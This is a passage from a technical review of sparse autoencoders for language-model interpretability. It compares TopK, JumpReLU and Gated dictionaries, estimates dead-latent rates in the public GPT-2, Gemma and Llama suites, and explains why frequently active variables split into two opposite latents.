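TopK also activates $k$ latents on tokens that need fewer, so some may fire there only because no stronger ones are available. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* reports better reconstruction on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B when the number of active latents can vary between tokens. TopK can also stop a dense latent from firing on tokens where $k$ other latents are stronger. Gao and colleagues suspect that this removes the weaker activations of their two densest GPT-2 latents, which fire on about 40% and 35% of tokens. All of these methods discard negative pre-activations, unlike the two-sided version of JumpReLU that Zhu and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*.

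### Gated, TopK and JumpReLU on Gemma 2 9B

*Jumping Ahead* compares JumpReLU and TopK with Gated autoencoders, an earlier design by largely the same researchers. A Gated autoencoder uses the same encoder direction to compute two numbers for each latent, one that determines whether the latent fires and one that sets its value. The L1 penalty applies only to the first, which avoids most of the shrinkage.

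A Gated autoencoder is mathematically equivalent to a JumpReLU autoencoder, but the two have different training losses. Any difference between the trained dictionaries must therefore come from training, so comparing them is a useful test of the penalty.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 131,000 latents on layers 9, 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B, using 8 billion tokens for each. They trained some Gated autoencoders with the original loss and resampling, and others without resampling but with each latent's L1 penalty weighted by the length of its decoder direction.

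JumpReLU had few dead latents at any of the three layers, without resampling or an auxiliary loss. TopK with AuxK also had few. The original Gated method had about 40% dead latents at layer 20 despite resampling, but the modified Gated loss avoided them without it. The same activation function can therefore give very different numbers of dead latents. The JumpReLU result does not show that the activation function prevents dead latents by itself, because the JumpReLU dictionaries also started with the encoder as the decoder's transpose and introduced the penalty gradually.

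TopK and JumpReLU consistently had more latents that fired on over 10% of tokens than Gated did. JumpReLU had about as many as TopK or fewer. The share of these latents was close to zero in the sparsest dictionaries and stayed below 0.06%, or fewer than 79 latents, even in those with the highest L0. Because L0 was below 100 in every dictionary, even this few latents can account for a noticeable part of it.

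The ranking was less clear at a threshold of 1%. Gated had about as many latents above this threshold as JumpReLU, and many more when L0 was high. In histograms for dictionaries with an L0 of about 70, TopK and JumpReLU had a small, separate group of very frequent latents. Gated had no such group but had more latents that fired on between 1% and 10% of tokens. This fits the idea that L1 replaces a few very frequent latents with a larger number that fire less often.

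The dense latents may also help reconstruction. At the same L0, JumpReLU reconstructed activations better than Gated and at least as well as TopK. Rajamanoharan and colleagues expected that changing the JumpReLU loss could reduce the number of dense latents, but thought this might also remove JumpReLU's advantage over Gated. If so, Gated may already be close to the best reconstruction possible without very frequent latents.

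Five people also rated 405 latents from 81 dictionaries and found no clear difference between the three types. These ratings provide almost no information about dense latents. If fewer than 0.06% of latents are dense, a random sample of 405 would contain fewer than one on average.

### Anthropic's comparison

Hoagy Cunningham and Tom Conerly looked at dense latents separately in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), which presents its results as preliminary. They compared TopK and Gated dictionaries with a standard ReLU dictionary trained with L1. The table gives the number of latents that fire more often than each of two thresholds.

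| Dictionary | L0 | Latents above 1% | Latents above 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, $k = 50$ | 50 | 261 | 8,076 |
| TopK, $k = 20$ | 20 | 54 | 2,855 |
| Gated | 37 | 8 | 4,998 |
| Standard ReLU | 38 | 13 | 360 |

TopK had the most latents that fired on more than 1% of tokens, even when its L0 was about half that of the others. Raising $k$ from 20 to 50 increased their number almost fivefold. Gated had slightly fewer latents above 1% than the standard dictionary, but many more between 0.1% and 1%. In the standard dictionary, the 13 latents above 1% can contribute at most 13 to L0, and the 347 between 0.1% and 1% can contribute at most about 3.5. More than half of its L0 must therefore come from latents that fire on less than 0.1% of tokens.

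The Gated result differs from the one on Gemma 2 9B, where Gated SAEs had at least as many latents with firing rates above 1% as JumpReLU SAEs. The two experiments used different models and training settings, so neither shows how the architectures rank on this measure in general.

Cunningham and Conerly scored the readability of 100 latents without knowing which dictionary each came from, and found no discernible difference between the dictionaries. They left out the weakest activations because these looked different in TopK and Gated dictionaries and would have revealed the source. However, weak activations may be a large part of what needs explaining in a dense latent.

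Cunningham and Conerly then examined the densest latents of a TopK dictionary with 256,000 latents and $k = 20$, trained on an 18-layer model, and concluded that they did not seem pathological. But at $k = 100$, dozens of latents fired on more than one token in ten and seemed largely uninterpretable. They recommended using a lower L0, which TopK and Gated dictionaries allow without reconstructing worse than a standard dictionary. On this evidence, whether dense latents are interpretable depends at least as much on $k$ as on the choice of TopK.

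### Replacing TopK with a fixed threshold

He and colleagues replaced TopK in Llama Scope with one fixed threshold per dictionary so that whether a latent fired would depend on its own activation, not on whether others were stronger.

Gao and colleagues tested replacing TopK with a fixed threshold. When the threshold was high enough that fewer than $k$ latents fired on average, reconstruction was as good as with TopK at the same number of active latents. When it was low enough that more than $k$ fired, reconstruction was worse than with TopK. They removed this gap by also training the autoencoder to reconstruct with $4k$ latents, with a weight of one eighth on that second loss, but this made reconstruction at the original $k$ slightly worse.

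Replacing TopK with a fixed threshold can also greatly change how often an individual latent fires. Suppose a latent has a pre-activation of 1.0 on every token, and the value needed to be among the $k$ largest is uniformly distributed between 0.5 and 2.5 across tokens. Under TopK, the latent fires on 25% of tokens. With a fixed threshold of 0.9 it fires on every token, and with a threshold of 1.1 it is dead.

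Differences in activation length add to this effect. They hardly change which latents TopK selects, but longer activations push more latents past a fixed threshold. He et al. scale all activations by a single constant, which preserves these differences. Gao et al. scale each activation to length 1 before encoding it, so a fixed threshold should change firing frequencies less in their dictionaries.

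## Dead-latent rates in the GPT-2, Gemma and Llama dictionaries

The papers on OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope do not report a measured dead rate for each released dictionary. The available evidence comes from general remarks in those papers, test dictionaries for the same models, and two dictionaries for closed models. Dead latents seem rare in most residual-stream dictionaries for language models, but they are common in attention-output dictionaries trained without a remedy for them and in some very wide dictionaries.

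### The published figures

One smaller release, the *SmolLM2-135M Layer-Complete Top-K SAE Suite*, does state a dead-latent rate. Its 30 dictionaries, available on Hugging Face, cover every layer of a 135-million-parameter language model, and it reports no dead latents in any of them. The table lists it alongside the main suites and the test dictionaries that come closest to supplying the missing rates. "Transposed start" means that the encoder is initialized as the decoder's transpose.

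| Dictionary | Site | Width | Activation function | Remedy | Counting rule | Dead rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom's suite, GPT-2 small | Residual stream | 24,576 | ReLU with L1 | Ghost gradients (faulty), bias at geometric median | None given | No figure on the model card | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI's suite, GPT-2 small | Residual stream, attention output, MLP output | 32k, 128k | TopK | AuxK, transposed start | 10 million tokens | No figure for each; almost none in general | Gao and colleagues |
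| Test on GPT-2 small | Residual stream | 2 million | TopK | None | 10 million tokens | Up to 90% | Gao and colleagues |
| Test on GPT-2 small | Residual stream | 8,192 | TopK | None | 100,000 tokens | Near zero | Simon and colleagues |
| Gemma Scope | Residual stream, attention output, MLP output | 16k to 1M | JumpReLU | Transposed start, gradual penalty | None given | No figure | Lieberum and colleagues |
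| Gemma 2 9B, layers 9, 20 and 31 | See text | 131k | JumpReLU | Transposed start, gradual penalty | Under one firing per 10 million tokens | Few | Rajamanoharan and colleagues |
| Llama Scope | Residual stream, attention output, MLP output, transcoder | 32k, 128k | TopK, then JumpReLU | Gradual lowering of $k$; transposed start except in transcoders | 100,000 tokens | No measured figure; about 10% was a training guide | He and colleagues |
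| Tests on Llama-3.1-8B | Residual stream, three layers | 32,768 | TopK | No AuxK | 10 million tokens | 0.06% to 8.0% at L0 = 64 | Wang and colleagues |
| Tests on Llama-3.1-8B | Attention output, three layers | 32,768 | TopK | No AuxK | 10 million tokens | 54.7% to 75.7% at L0 = 64 | Wang and colleagues |
| SmolLM2 suite | Residual stream | 18,432 | TopK | AuxK | None given with the rate | 0% | *SmolLM2-135M Layer-Complete Top-K SAE Suite* |
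| GPT-4 (closed) | Residual stream | 16 million | TopK | AuxK, transposed start | 10 million tokens | 7% | Gao and colleagues |
| Claude 3 Sonnet (closed) | Residual stream | 34 million | ReLU | | 10 million tokens | About 65% | Gao and colleagues, citing Anthropic |

The ghost gradients in Bloom's GPT-2 suite did not work as intended, because the code applied the exponential after ReLU. In a ReLU dictionary, a dead latent has a negative pre-activation on every token, which ReLU turns into zero. The exponential is then always 1, so the encoder weights of a dead latent received no gradient. The later layers still had few dead latents. The starting bias may have helped. According to the model card, it was at the geometric median of the activations, so training did not have to move it far in its 300 million tokens.

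For the OpenAI suite, Gao and colleagues say only that AuxK removes almost all dead latents by the end of training. They also plotted the firing frequencies of GPT-2 latents over 15 million tokens. On a logarithmic scale, the frequencies followed a single, roughly normal distribution, without the separate groups that Bricken and colleagues had seen. AuxK acts on any latent that has not fired for 10 million tokens, so one firing in 10 million tokens is close to the lowest frequency this training allows. A low dead rate measured with the same 10-million-token threshold is therefore partly a sign that AuxK worked as intended.

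An earlier study by Rajamanoharan and colleagues provides better evidence on dead latents in Gemma Scope than the Gemma Scope paper does. It found few dead latents in JumpReLU dictionaries trained on Gemma 2 9B, though it covered only one width and three of the model's 42 layers. Lieberum and colleagues mention in the Gemma Scope paper that some of their dictionaries had already appeared in that study.

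He et al. used the 10% figure for Llama Scope only to guide training, and did not report it as a result. They evaluated L0, reconstruction and language-model loss on 50 million tokens of held-out text. Counting dead latents over the same text would have covered 500 times as many tokens as the count behind the guide, which used 100,000.

### How thorough each count is

The number of tokens in a count does not tell us how thoroughly it tests each latent, because the average latent fires less often in a wider dictionary. In a count of $N$ tokens, it fires

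$$\frac{\text{L0} \times N}{M}$$

times, where $M$ is the width. The next table gives this number for several of the dictionaries above. The last column gives the chance that a latent looks dead if it fires a hundredth as often as the average one, assuming independent tokens. The L0 of 50 for the two closed models is only an assumption, to allow a comparison.

| Dictionary | Width | L0 | Tokens | Average firings per latent | Chance that a rare latent looks dead |
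|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B tests | 32,768 | 64 | 10 million | 19,500 | about 0 |
| Gemma Scope, narrowest at layer 20 of 9B | 16,384 | 50 | 20.5 million | 62,500 | about 0 |
| Gemma Scope, 524k at the same layer | 524,288 | 50 | 20.5 million | 1,950 | about 0 |
| Llama Scope, narrow | 32,768 | 50 | 100,000 | 150 | 22% |
| Llama Scope, wide | 131,072 | 50 | 100,000 | 38 | 68% |
| GPT-2 test | 2 million | 32 | 10 million | 150 | 22% |
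| GPT-4 | 16 million | 50 (assumed) | 10 million | 30 | 74% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 34 million | 50 (assumed) | 10 million | 15 | 86% |

By this measure, 100,000 tokens test a narrow Llama Scope dictionary about as thoroughly as 10 million tokens test the two-million-latent dictionary for GPT-2. The most frequent latents raise the average, so most latents fire less often than average.

For the Llama-3.1-8B tests, the length of the count makes almost no difference. A latent would have to fire about 28,000 times less often than the average to have an even chance of being missed, so the high rates for attention outputs must come from latents that are dead or very nearly so. The rates for the two closed models are less certain. Some of the 22 million latents counted as dead on Claude 3 Sonnet may represent things too rare to appear in 10 million tokens. A count over a billion tokens would separate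 these from the truly dead, but Gao and colleagues cite only the one figure.

### Width

In dictionaries trained without a remedy for dead latents, the share of dead latents rises with width. On one residual-stream layer of Llama-3.1-8B, Wang and colleagues found that 27% of latents were dead at a width of 16,384 and 61% at 65,536, with an L0 of 32. The average latent in the wider dictionary fires about 4,900 times in 10 million tokens, so the larger number of rare latents can't explain the difference. The GPT-2 test, in which up to 90% of latents were dead, fits this trend, though it comes from a different model.

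The wider Llama dictionary had about 25,600 live latents, compared with about 12,000 in the narrower one. This increase is evidence against surplus width as the reason for the dead latents. If the narrower dictionary already had more latents than the layer had features, widening it should not have added live ones. Conjecture had proposed estimating the number of features from the width at which dead latents begin to appear. On this layer, that method would have given an estimate below 16,384, well under the number of live latents in the wider dictionary.

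Zhengfu He and colleagues argue that wide dictionaries find new features rather than only dividing the same ones more finely. Their example is a latent in a wide dictionary for layer 15 of Llama that fires only on Brexit, while the most similar latent in the narrower dictionaries responds to historical movements in general. This could equally be called a finer division, and a single example doesn't settle the question, but the extra latents were not useless in either case.

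A more likely reason is that each latent in a wide dictionary gets less training. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for convergence on GPT-4 grows roughly as the width to the power 0.65. Going from 131,072 latents to 16 million multiplies the width by 128 but the tokens needed by only about 23. With the same $k$, the average latent therefore fires 18% as many times over the run. They note that this trend must break down at some width, because the number of tokens that train each latent would otherwise approach zero.

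Remedies seem to prevent most of the rise in dead latents with width. The GPT-4 dictionary is eight times as wide as the GPT-2 test dictionary, yet only 7% of its latents were dead. Longer training may have lowered that share, because Gao and colleagues did not have enough compute to train the GPT-4 dictionary to convergence, and in their GPT-2 test the number of dead latents generally fell during training with a remedy. They also noticed informally that lowering the learning rate reduced the number of dead latents.

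The two closed-model dictionaries differ in too many ways for the 65% on Claude 3 Sonnet to be good evidence on the other side. The Claude dictionary is twice as wide, uses ReLU instead of TopK, and comes from a different model and training recipe. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap, as could rare latents that did not fire during a count of this length.

Gemma Scope would provide the cleanest test of whether wider dictionaries have a larger share of dead latents. Lieberum and colleagues trained dictionaries of six widths, from 16,384 to 524,288 latents, on the same layer of Gemma 2 9B with the same penalty weight. Their histograms, computed over 20.5 million tokens, show most latents firing less often as the width grows. This is mostly because L0 stays at about 50, so the average firing frequency has to fall from 0.31% to 0.0095% whether or not any latents die. Anyone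 with the weights could settle the question for JumpReLU by counting the latents that never fired in those tokens.

### L0

In the Llama tests, TopK dictionaries had more dead latents at a lower L0, as SynthSAEBench had suggested. At layer 15 of the residual stream, the dead share was 0.12% at an L0 of 128, 8.0% at 64 and 45.7% at 32. Counting over too few tokens does not explain the increase, because even at an L0 of 32 the average latent fires almost 10,000 times.

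Llama Scope says that dead latents are rarely an issue. This is quite plausible for layers 7 and 23, where Wang and colleagues found less than 0.1% dead at an L0 of 64. It is less certain for layer 15, because Llama Scope's L0 of 50 falls in the range where that layer's dead share changes fastest. Gradually lowering $k$ may have kept the dead share low there, but we can't tell without a count for the released dictionary.

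There is less evidence for JumpReLU. The synthetic experiments found few dead latents at any L0 after some tuning, and results from the three layers of Gemma 2 9B are consistent with this. Gemma Scope would allow a much larger test because it has more than 2,000 dictionaries, including several with different L0 for each site and width.

### The mean activation

The ratio $\gamma$ compares the length of the mean activation with the spread around it. Simon and colleagues measured it for GPT-2, two sizes of Pythia, and two sizes of ModernBERT, a newer model that reads text in both directions. They did not measure it for Gemma or Llama. The table gives the share of dead latents before training at one layer of each model, with a width of 8,192 and $k = 64$.

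| Model | Layer | Dead with bias at zero | Dead with bias at geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 2 | 3.6% | 0% |
| Pythia-410M | 18 | 10.3% | 0% |
| GPT-2 | 11 | 32.7% | 0% |
| ModernBERT-Large | 25 | 51.3% | 0% |
| ModernBERT | 5 | 67.5% | 0% |

So dictionaries for language models do not always start with few dead latents, even though Simon and colleagues could train dictionaries with no dead latents on the middle layers they tried. The important factor is which kind of dead latent they start with. The TopK formula gives shares like those in the table when $\gamma$ is roughly between 1 and 2, although it is only approximate at such low values. At a $\gamma$ of 2, fewer than 2% of latents are below zero on all of 100,000 tokens. The other dead latents are sometimes above zero but never among the $k$ largest, and in the toy experiments latents like these recovered early in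 training without any change in the bias. In the protein models, by contrast, as many as 99% of latents were dead at the start, and a large part of them were stuck below zero.

For GPT-2, $\gamma$ explains the near-zero rate of dead latents well. Simon and colleagues put its typical value below 1, and for values in that range, the formula predicts that at most 3% of latents start out dead.

The ModernBERT models also show that the choice of centre matters. A few of their tokens have extremely long activations, which pull the ordinary mean away from most of the others. At layer 16 of ModernBERT, starting the bias at the ordinary mean raised the initial dead share from 55% to 89%, while starting it at the geometric median brought the share to zero. Gao and colleagues found such activations in GPT-2 too, where the first token of each context has an activation more than ten times as long as the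 others in most layers. They scale every activation to the same length, and Bloom used the geometric median, so this should have little effect on either suite. Gemma Scope and Llama Scope leave out the start token.

For Gemma, the low dead rate at three layers after training is compatible with either a low or a moderately high $\gamma$. Lieberum and colleagues started the decoder bias at zero but subtracted it from the activations during training, so learning it could revive latents. Training a 131k dictionary on 8 billion tokens took almost 2 million steps. In the toy experiments, that was enough for the bias to cover about 90% of the mean even at a $\gamma$ of 20. JumpReLU does not prevent dead latents by itself, since Simon and colleagues found that 63% of latents were dead in a JumpReLU dictionary for one image model without centring, and none were dead with it.

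Llama Scope could tell us more, because of a detail in its encoder. He and colleagues also started the decoder bias at zero, but their encoder does not subtract it. Learning the bias therefore changes no pre-activation. A latent that starts below zero on every token gets no gradient of its own, and there is no revival loss, so it stays dead for the whole run. By the formula from the toy experiments, the share of such latents should be about

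$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad C \approx 6.0 \text{ for a billion training tokens}$$

The formula gives a dead fraction of 0.1% at a $\gamma$ of 2, 12% at 5 and 27% at 10. If the residual-stream dictionaries met the 10% guide, their $\gamma$ was probably below 5. Heavy tails would allow a somewhat higher $\gamma$, because rare large signals can activate a latent that the formula counts as dead.

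Gradually lowering $k$ helps with the other kind of dead latent. For a narrow Llama Scope dictionary with a $\gamma$ of 2, the TopK formula gives roughly 80% dead latents over 100,000 tokens if $k$ is 50 from the start. The share falls to about 16% if $k$ is 4,096, because a latent then only has to rank in the top eighth on some token. This could explain why He and colleagues saw some latents stay inactive for half the run when they kept $k$ fixed, and why they needed no auxiliary loss once they lowered it gradually.

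Computing $\gamma$ takes one batch of activations and would test the mean's role more directly than these arguments do. Layers 7, 15 and 23 of Llama-3.1-8B would be good layers to test first, because their dead shares differ widely although their effective ranks are almost the same. If the mean is responsible for the difference, layer 15 should have the highest $\gamma$ of the three and layer 23 the lowest.

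### Attention outputs

On Llama-3.1-8B, dictionaries trained on attention outputs have a much higher share of dead latents than those trained on the residual stream. At an L0 of 32, Wang and colleagues found 70.5% dead latents in the best attention layer they tested and 45.7% in the worst residual-stream layer. All six dictionaries had the same width, none used AuxK, and the counts covered enough tokens to be reliable.

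In Wang and colleagues' plain attention dictionaries with the same width and L0 as Llama Scope's narrow ones, between 47% and 79% of the latents were dead. Llama Scope's released attention dictionaries were trained with a gradually falling $k$, so their rates may be lower, but 10% would be a poor estimate. With AuxK, the dead share in the same tests was 1% or less, so attention dictionaries do not inevitably have many dead latents.

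It is still unclear whether low rank is the cause. Attention outputs have an effective rank of about 60%, far above the 2% below which centring failed in Simon and colleagues' tests, but the two figures are based on different definitions. Wang and colleagues compute effective rank from singular values, while Simon and colleagues compute it from variances, which are proportional to the squared singular values. Squaring exaggerates the differences between directions. If one of two singular values is nine times the other, the effective rank is 1.4 by the first definition and 1.07 by the second. Attention outputs would therefore be below 60% by Simon and colleagues' definition, though probably still far above 2%.

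OpenAI's attention dictionaries for GPT-2 were trained with the AuxK auxiliary loss, so they should have few dead latents even though GPT-2's attention outputs also have a low rank. Lieberum and colleagues trained Gemma Scope's attention dictionaries on the concatenated outputs of the individual heads, before the matrix that combines them. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the low rank to that matrix. If they are right about this, and right that low rank causes dead latents, Gemma Scope's attention dictionaries should have far fewer dead latents than plain ones for Llama, even though neither had an auxiliary loss.

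## Why a frequently active variable becomes two opposite latents

If a language model stores each token's distance from the start of the text along one direction of the residual stream, nearly every token's activation has some component in that direction, so no sparse latent can represent it. Theory predicts that an autoencoder will use two latents with opposite directions, each firing on up to half of all tokens. A competing explanation is that dense latents are blends of several sparse features and appear when L0 is badly chosen.

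### One variable, one or two latents

Dorrell works out the best dictionary for a single number $x$ that varies between tokens. In one dimension, a decoder direction of length 1 can only be +1 or −1. Latents cannot be negative, so a latent with direction +1 can only add to the decoder bias $b$, and a latent with direction −1 can only subtract from it.

If the L1 penalty is very small, the dictionary reconstructs every value almost exactly, and the best dictionary is the one that does this with the least activation. A value $x_i$ needs $|x_i - b|$ units, from the upward latent if it lies above the bias and from the downward latent if it lies below. The total is

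$$\sum_i |x_i - b|$$

and the median minimises it. Take the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 3. With the bias at −2, the upward latent can reach all of them alone, for 11 units of activation. Raising the bias to −1 saves one unit on each of the four higher values and adds one for the value at −2, so the total falls by 3. The savings stop at the median.

| Bias | Downward latent | Upward latent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
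| −2 (minimum) | none | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 11 |
| −1 | 1 | 1, 2, 4 | 8 |
| 0 (median) | 2, 1 | 1, 3 | 7 |
| 1 | 3, 2, 1 | 2 | 8 |

Two latents are therefore better than one here, with 7 units compared to 11. With the bias at the median, neither latent fires on more than half the data, because at most half of the values can lie above the median and at most half below it. A bias at the mean would not guarantee this. The mean of the five values is 0.2, and a bias there would make the downward latent fire on three of them.

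For the values 0, 0, 0, 1 and 3, the median is also the minimum, so no value lies below the bias and one upward latent is enough, with a total penalty of 4 units. In general, a variable gets one latent if it is at its minimum or its maximum more than half the time, and two otherwise. A single latent points up if the variable is usually at its minimum and down if it is usually at its maximum.

If a yes-or-no feature is present on 70% of tokens, its median is the value for "present". The bias therefore includes that value, and the only latent fires on the 30% of tokens where the feature is absent.

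Position in a 128-token context is a clearer case for two latents. If the model stores positions 1 to 128 as evenly spaced values, the best bias is in the middle. One latent then fires on early tokens and the other on late ones, and together they average 32 units of activation per token. A single latent would average 63.5.

### When the penalty is not negligible

The halfway threshold also follows from the errors that the penalty leaves behind. Suppose a share $q$ of tokens is at the minimum, and a single latent represents the rest. With a penalty weight of $\lambda$, that latent falls short by $\lambda$ whenever it fires. The bias shifts until the errors average zero, so the tokens at the minimum must have an error in the other direction, of size

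$$\lambda\,\frac{1-q}{q}$$

A new latent can lower the loss only if some error is larger than $\lambda$, which here requires $q$ to be below one half. For the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 3, $q$ is 0.2 and the error at the minimum is $4\lambda$, so a downward latent helps. For 0, 0, 0, 1 and 3, $q$ is 0.6 and the error is $0.67\lambda$, so it doesn't help. This calculation assumes that $\lambda$ is small compared with the gaps between values, and Dorrell expects the threshold to move slightly when it isn't.

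Values within $\lambda$ of the bias activate neither latent. In the position example, if $\lambda$ is ten positions, neither latent fires on the middle 20 tokens, and each fires on 42% of the context. The best bias is also no longer exactly the median, because the loss is quadratic in errors within $\lambda$ and roughly linear in larger ones.

In one dimension, a cluster of unusually high values does not get its own latent, because any third latent would have to point up or down, like the two already there. To reach a value 30 units above the bias, it would need the same 30 units of activation as the existing upward latent. This fits Dorrell's simulation with ten latents, in which eight ended up dead.

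An ordinary ReLU encoder can compute this solution exactly:

$$f_{\text{up}} = \max(0,\; x - b - \lambda), \qquad f_{\text{down}} = \max(0,\; b - x - \lambda)$$

The one-dimensional result therefore applies to real sparse autoencoders with an L1 penalty, as well as to an ideal one whose latent values can be set freely.

### Allowing negative values

If non-negativity causes the split, an activation function that permits negative values should remove it. AbsoluteTopK, also called AbsTopK, is such a function. It keeps the $k$ pre-activations that are furthest from zero in either direction, together with their signs:

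$$f_i = z_i \ \text{ if } |z_i| \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest absolute values, otherwise } 0$$

A single latent can then take the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 3. The total size of its activations is still 7, but it fires on four of the five values, whereas each latent in the pair fired on two, so it adds as much to L0 as the pair did. AbsoluteTopK should therefore replace the pair with one dense latent.

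Sun and colleagues compared activation functions in sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream of Gemma 2. According to Dorrell, the autoencoders trained with TopK or JumpReLU had dense latents in antipodal pairs, and the pairs disappeared with AbsoluteTopK. This is good evidence that the pairing comes from the activation function, but it doesn't show what the shared direction represents.

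*AbsTopK* (2025) argues more broadly for allowing negative values. Many concepts have two ends, such as male and female or positive and negative sentiment, and a non-negative dictionary must either split each concept into two latents or lose one end. JumpReLU can also be changed to allow negative values, with one threshold for positive pre-activations and another for negative ones. A signed latent can replace two non-negative ones, which *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes as effectively doubling the dictionary's capacity for the same number of parameters.

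However, a signed latent can also merge two unrelated features. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests a toy model in which pairs of true features point in opposite directions and never occur together. A non-negative dictionary with two latents per pair learned one direction for each feature. A signed dictionary with half as many latents learned one direction per pair, with the sign indicating which feature was present.

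In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, the simplest form of superposition stored two rare features in opposite directions, and language models may well do the same. An antipodal pair of latents could therefore be either one variable that the autoencoder split in two or two features that the language model stored in opposite directions. AbsoluteTopK would merge the latents in both cases.

How often two opposite latents fire helps distinguish a pair of rare features from a single variable. If each latent fires on 0.1% of tokens, neither is active on at least 99.8% of them, and two rare features are a natural explanation. If each fires on 40% of tokens and they never fire together, one of them is active on 80% of tokens. That is hard to reconcile with superposition, which works only when features are inactive on most tokens.

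### Dense latents as blends of sparse features

*Sparse but Wrong*, by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, shows how a dictionary can learn wrong directions even when all the true features are sparse. In toy models with known features, autoencoders separated the features properly only at the right L0. When L0 was too low, latents mixed features that tend to occur together, because this improved reconstruction. When L0 was too high, the autoencoders learned other solutions that also mixed features.

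When L0 is set too low, training can learn a wrong direction because it gives a better reconstruction than the true one. Suppose two perpendicular features, A and B, both have strength 1, and the data consist of equal numbers of tokens with A alone, B alone and both. The true L0 is 1.33, but the dictionary uses TopK with $k = 1$. With one latent for each true feature, the dictionary misses a feature on every token that has both, and the average squared error is 0.33. Turning the latent for A about 32 degrees towards B reduces the error to 0.13.

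Blends of this kind need not be dense. The turned latent fires on tokens with A, as often as a correct latent for A would if L0 were high enough. A low L0 also leaves little room for dense latents, because the firing frequencies of all latents sum to L0.

A high L0 is a more likely source. Suppose A and B each occur on 6% of tokens, never together and never with any other feature, and $k$ is 2. One of the two available places is then unnecessary. Two latents with decoder directions $A - 0.2B$ and $B - 0.2A$ can reconstruct the data perfectly, because

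$$A \approx 1.04\,(A - 0.2B) + 0.21\,(B - 0.2A)$$

and the same holds for B with the two numbers swapped. Both latents now fire whenever either feature is present, which is 12% of tokens. Neither feature is dense, but both latents are.

The correct dictionary would also reconstruct these tokens perfectly, so the TopK loss does not favor it over the blended one. An L1 penalty would favor it because, with decoder directions of length 1, the blended latents need 1.27 units of activation per token, compared with 1 for the correct latent. Blends like these could therefore be one reason why TopK dictionaries have more very frequent latents than dictionaries trained with L1, although nobody has shown that they are.

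### Telling the two accounts apart

The easiest check on a dense latent is to find the latent most nearly opposite to it and see whether they fire together. If the two split a single variable, their decoder directions should have a cosine similarity close to −1, and they should never fire on the same token. In the blending example above, the similarity is only −0.38, and the latents always fire together. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop paper, reports that most latents firing on more than 10% of tokens have an opposite partner that never fires on the same token. This favours the single-variable account for the latents with a partner, but not for the rest.

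Subtracting the downward latent's value from the upward latent's then gives a signed number for each token. If the pair represents a real variable such as position, this number should track the same quantity above and below zero. If it represents a blend, different ranges of the number or different groups of tokens would probably have different explanations.

Retraining at several values of L0 is a better test, though it takes more compute. A pair that represents one variable should reappear with roughly the same direction each time, while blends should separate as L0 approaches the right value. Both kinds of dense latent may exist, since Anthropic found dense latents much harder to interpret at $k = 100$ than at $k = 20$.

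The workshop paper found that the dense latents spanned much the same space across random seeds, but the individual latents differed. The shared space suggests that the dense latents reflect something in the activations. The differences between individual latents are harder to reconcile with the simplest version of the theory, in which each dense variable has its own fixed line.

The two findings are compatible if the model has several dense variables at once. Suppose two of them are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. The average L1 penalty is then the same for any two perpendicular axes in their plane, so it does not favor the axes of the original variables. Different training runs could therefore produce antipodal pairs along different axes. These latents would also be blends, but of dense variables, and changing L0 would not necessarily separate those variables.

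*Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not* tests whether dense latents come from a small dense part of the activations. Alongside the autoencoder, it adds a linear path that can carry a few directions on every token without using any latents. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a 24-dimensional path reduced the number of dense latents by up to 84%. It also improved performance on sparse probing, which tests whether a few latents can identify a known concept.

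If each dimension replaced one antipodal pair, 24 dimensions could account for up to 48 dense latents. The result is expected if most dense latents represent a few dense variables, but it does not rule out blends of sparse features. The linear path could also carry directions that many sparse features share, and it changes how much of the activation is left for the latents to reconstruct at a given L0. A stronger test would check whether each absorbed direction tracks one quantity across most tokens.

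### How far the theory reaches

Dorrell's result depends on the L1 penalty, but most of the public dictionaries use TopK or JumpReLU. Penalising the number of active latents can lead to a different solution. For the values 0, 0, 2, 3 and 5, the best bias under L1 is the median, 2, which gives two latents that each fire on two values. If the penalty is the same for every firing, whatever its size, the best bias is 0, the most common value. A single latent then fires on three values, or 60% of the data, compared with four firings for the pair.

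The 50% limit therefore does not follow for JumpReLU. Still, Dorrell points out that it matches Sun and colleagues' results, in which no dense latent fired on more than half of tokens. One possible reason is that many variables have most of their values near the middle. If the bias is set there, a JumpReLU dictionary can leave many tokens unencoded with little reconstruction error. For a normally distributed variable with a standard deviation of 1, thresholds of 0.5 on each side would mean that 38% of tokens activate neither latent and each latent fires on 31%.

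The restriction to one dimension matters even more. Suppose a token lies 3 units along a position direction and 4 units along a perpendicular topic direction. Separate latents for position and topic need a total activation of 7, but one latent pointing straight at the token needs only 5. With unlimited width, the ideal dictionary would use such combined latents and have no pair for position. In this theory, pairs appear only because real dictionaries have too few latents to give every combination its own.

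A real ReLU encoder also generally cannot reach the best solution, because in many dimensions other features overlap with a latent's encoder direction and disturb its pre-activation. Dorrell checked how much this matters in Bloom's layer 8 dictionary for GPT-2, which does use L1. The theory requires that, on some token where one latent is off, the other reaches at least $1 - \cos\theta$ times its average value over all tokens, where $\theta$ is the angle between their decoder directions. For opposite latents, that is twice the average. All of the about 14 million ordered pairs passed, but a single token can be enough to pass.

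The same dictionary has latents that depend on position, but they only partly fit the one-dimensional picture. One fires on 6 to 38% of tokens at each of the first 40 positions and almost never later. Another fires on 9 to 22% of late tokens. If each were half of a simple position variable, it would fire on nearly every token at its end of the context. Dorrell saw such consistent firing only after applying the dictionary to layers it was not trained on. At layer 6, the early latent fired on every token in the first 40 positions, and at layer 4, the late latent fired on at least 99% of tokens after those positions.

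## Dense latents in the public dictionaries

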